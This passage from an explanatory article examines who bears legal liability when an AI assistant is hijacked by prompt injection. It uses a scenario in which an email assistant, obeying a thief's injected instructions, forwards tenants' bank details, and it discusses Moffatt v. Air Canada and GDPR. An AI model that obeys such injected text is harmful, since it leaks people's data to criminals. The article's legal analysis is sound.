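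The duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities started earlier, on 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that somebody is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A researcher's demonstration does not trigger the duty, because it is not actual exploitation. Microsoft would not have had to report Måløy's attack on Copilot for Word unless it had learned that somebody was using the attack against customers.

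### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known decision on a company's responsibility for its chatbot comes from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that Moffatt could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on another page of its website, did not allow applications after travel.

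Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. In February 2024, it found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. It awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

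The case supports the view that a company cannot treat its assistant as a separate party after a prompt injection. The property-management firm could not defend itself by arguing that the assistant had sent the bank details on its own initiative.

The Air Canada decision is also an imperfect precedent for an injection attack. The airline's chatbot gave a wrong answer without any outsider's involvement, whereas an injection involves a criminal who set out to cause the harm. The tribunal applied the law on negligent misstatement, which protects people who rely on what they are told. The tenants did not rely on anything the email assistant wrote, and most of them would not have known it existed, so their case would have to be about inadequate security. The tribunal had no reason to consider who had supplied the chatbot's technology, so it did not decide how an airline and a vendor should share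 a loss. Its decisions do not bind other courts.

A closer comparison would be a customer who uses a direct injection to make a chatbot promise a refund. That customer could hardly claim to have reasonably relied on the promise.

### Liability in the United States

The United States has no federal statute on who pays when an outsider hijacks an AI agent. Injured people have to use state law, mainly on negligence and defective products, and both kinds of claim are difficult. State courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses without a contract, and a company will argue that the attacker's crime broke the link between the company's carelessness and the harm. That argument is weaker if the crime was foreseeable, and vendors' own documents warn of prompt injection.

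One case has tested whether product liability law covers an AI application. A mother sued Google and Character Technologies, which runs a chatbot service, after her son's death. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let the product liability claims continue, including a claim that Google had supplied a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial. The case involved no attacker, but a claim like the one against Google might be made against a vendor whose model runs inside another company's assistant.

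Since January 2026, California has barred the defence that Air Canada tried. Companies that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot avoid liability by arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or blame each other.

Of the proposals in Congress, the SAFE AI Act would change the vendor's position most. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The bill is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law.

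A court would have to decide whether forwarding bank details on a thief's instructions was an "unintended" action, since the thief intended it but the vendor and the firm did not. If only the developer's intent counted, vendors would be liable for many successful injections, including those a careful builder could have contained. Congress could avoid much of this uncertainty by defining the term and stating whether a builder's careless design reduces the vendor's share of liability.

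### Who pays for the leaked bank details

In Ireland, the tenants' strongest claim would be under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The property-management firm is the controller because it decides why and how to use the tenants' data. The software company is its processor, which handles the data on the firm's behalf, and the companies that supply and host the model are probably further processors. The GDPR requires all of them to have security appropriate to the risk.

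The tenants can claim for financial loss and for distress. In a 2023 case about a cyberattack on Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a well-founded fear that leaked data will be misused can count as damage. It also ruled that the controller has to prove its security was appropriate, although a leak alone does not prove that it was poor. The firm would therefore have to explain why it gave the assistant access to every mailbox when one shared folder would have been enough.

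A tenant could also claim against the software company if that company had failed in its own security duties, for example by letting the assistant send mail to new addresses without approval. If several companies are responsible, each can be liable to the tenant for the whole loss, and one that pays it can then recover the others' shares from them.

The contracts matter at that second stage. Suppose 1,000 tenants lose €500 each, a total of €500,000. A court finds the firm 20 per cent responsible, the software company 60 per cent and the model vendor 20 per cent. The software company paid the vendor €20,000 in the previous year, and a court applies the vendor's standard terms to claims between the two.

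| Party | Share of the fault | What it pays if the 12-month limit applies | What it pays if it can also use the customer's indemnity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property-management firm | €100,000 | €100,000 | €100,000 |
| Software company | €300,000 | €380,000 | €400,000 |
| Model vendor | €100,000 | €20,000 | €0 |

In the third column, the tenants recover from the firm, the firm recovers €400,000 from the software company, and the software company can recover only €20,000 of the vendor's share. The vendor might pay even less if a court classed the loss as indirect. In the last column, the tenants sue the vendor directly, and the vendor passes its share back to the software company.

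These figures also depend on the software company paying its share. If it had limited its liability to the firm or went out of business, the firm would bear much of that share. The tenants should still recover in full from any solvent company that is liable to them. But a small landlord's agent could end up paying for a weakness in a model that it did not choose and could not test.

### What the courts have yet to decide

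No court appears to have decided who must pay for a prompt injection. Several rulings would settle different parts of the question.

| Open question | Ruling that would settle it |
|---|---|
| Is a model defective if it sometimes obeys text from strangers? | A judgment from the EU's Court of Justice on the safety people can expect from an AI assistant |
| Is a rented model a component of the product that uses it? | A product liability judgment against a vendor whose model another company built into its product |
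| Does giving an assistant access to every mailbox breach the duty to protect personal data? | A GDPR judgment about a leak that an injection caused |
| Can a vendor use the customer's indemnity when its own poor training contributed to the harm? | A judgment on a clause like Anthropic's |
| Do US vendors owe a duty of care to people whose data passes through their customers' products? | A decision by a state's highest court |

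The question about indemnities may take the longest to resolve. Anthropic sends disputes with its business customers to a single arbitrator, in Dublin for European customers and in San Francisco for most others, and its customers give up the right to join a class action. OpenAI's 2025 agreement also required arbitration. Arbitrators' decisions are usually private and do not bind anyone outside the dispute, so a builder could win a dispute over an injection without other builders learning of it.

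Neither the tenants nor a data protection authority has agreed to arbitrate, so the first public ruling is more likely to come from a case brought by one of them, probably against the organisation that held the data. Such a case could settle what that organisation owed the tenants without deciding how much of the cost it could recover from the builder or the vendor.
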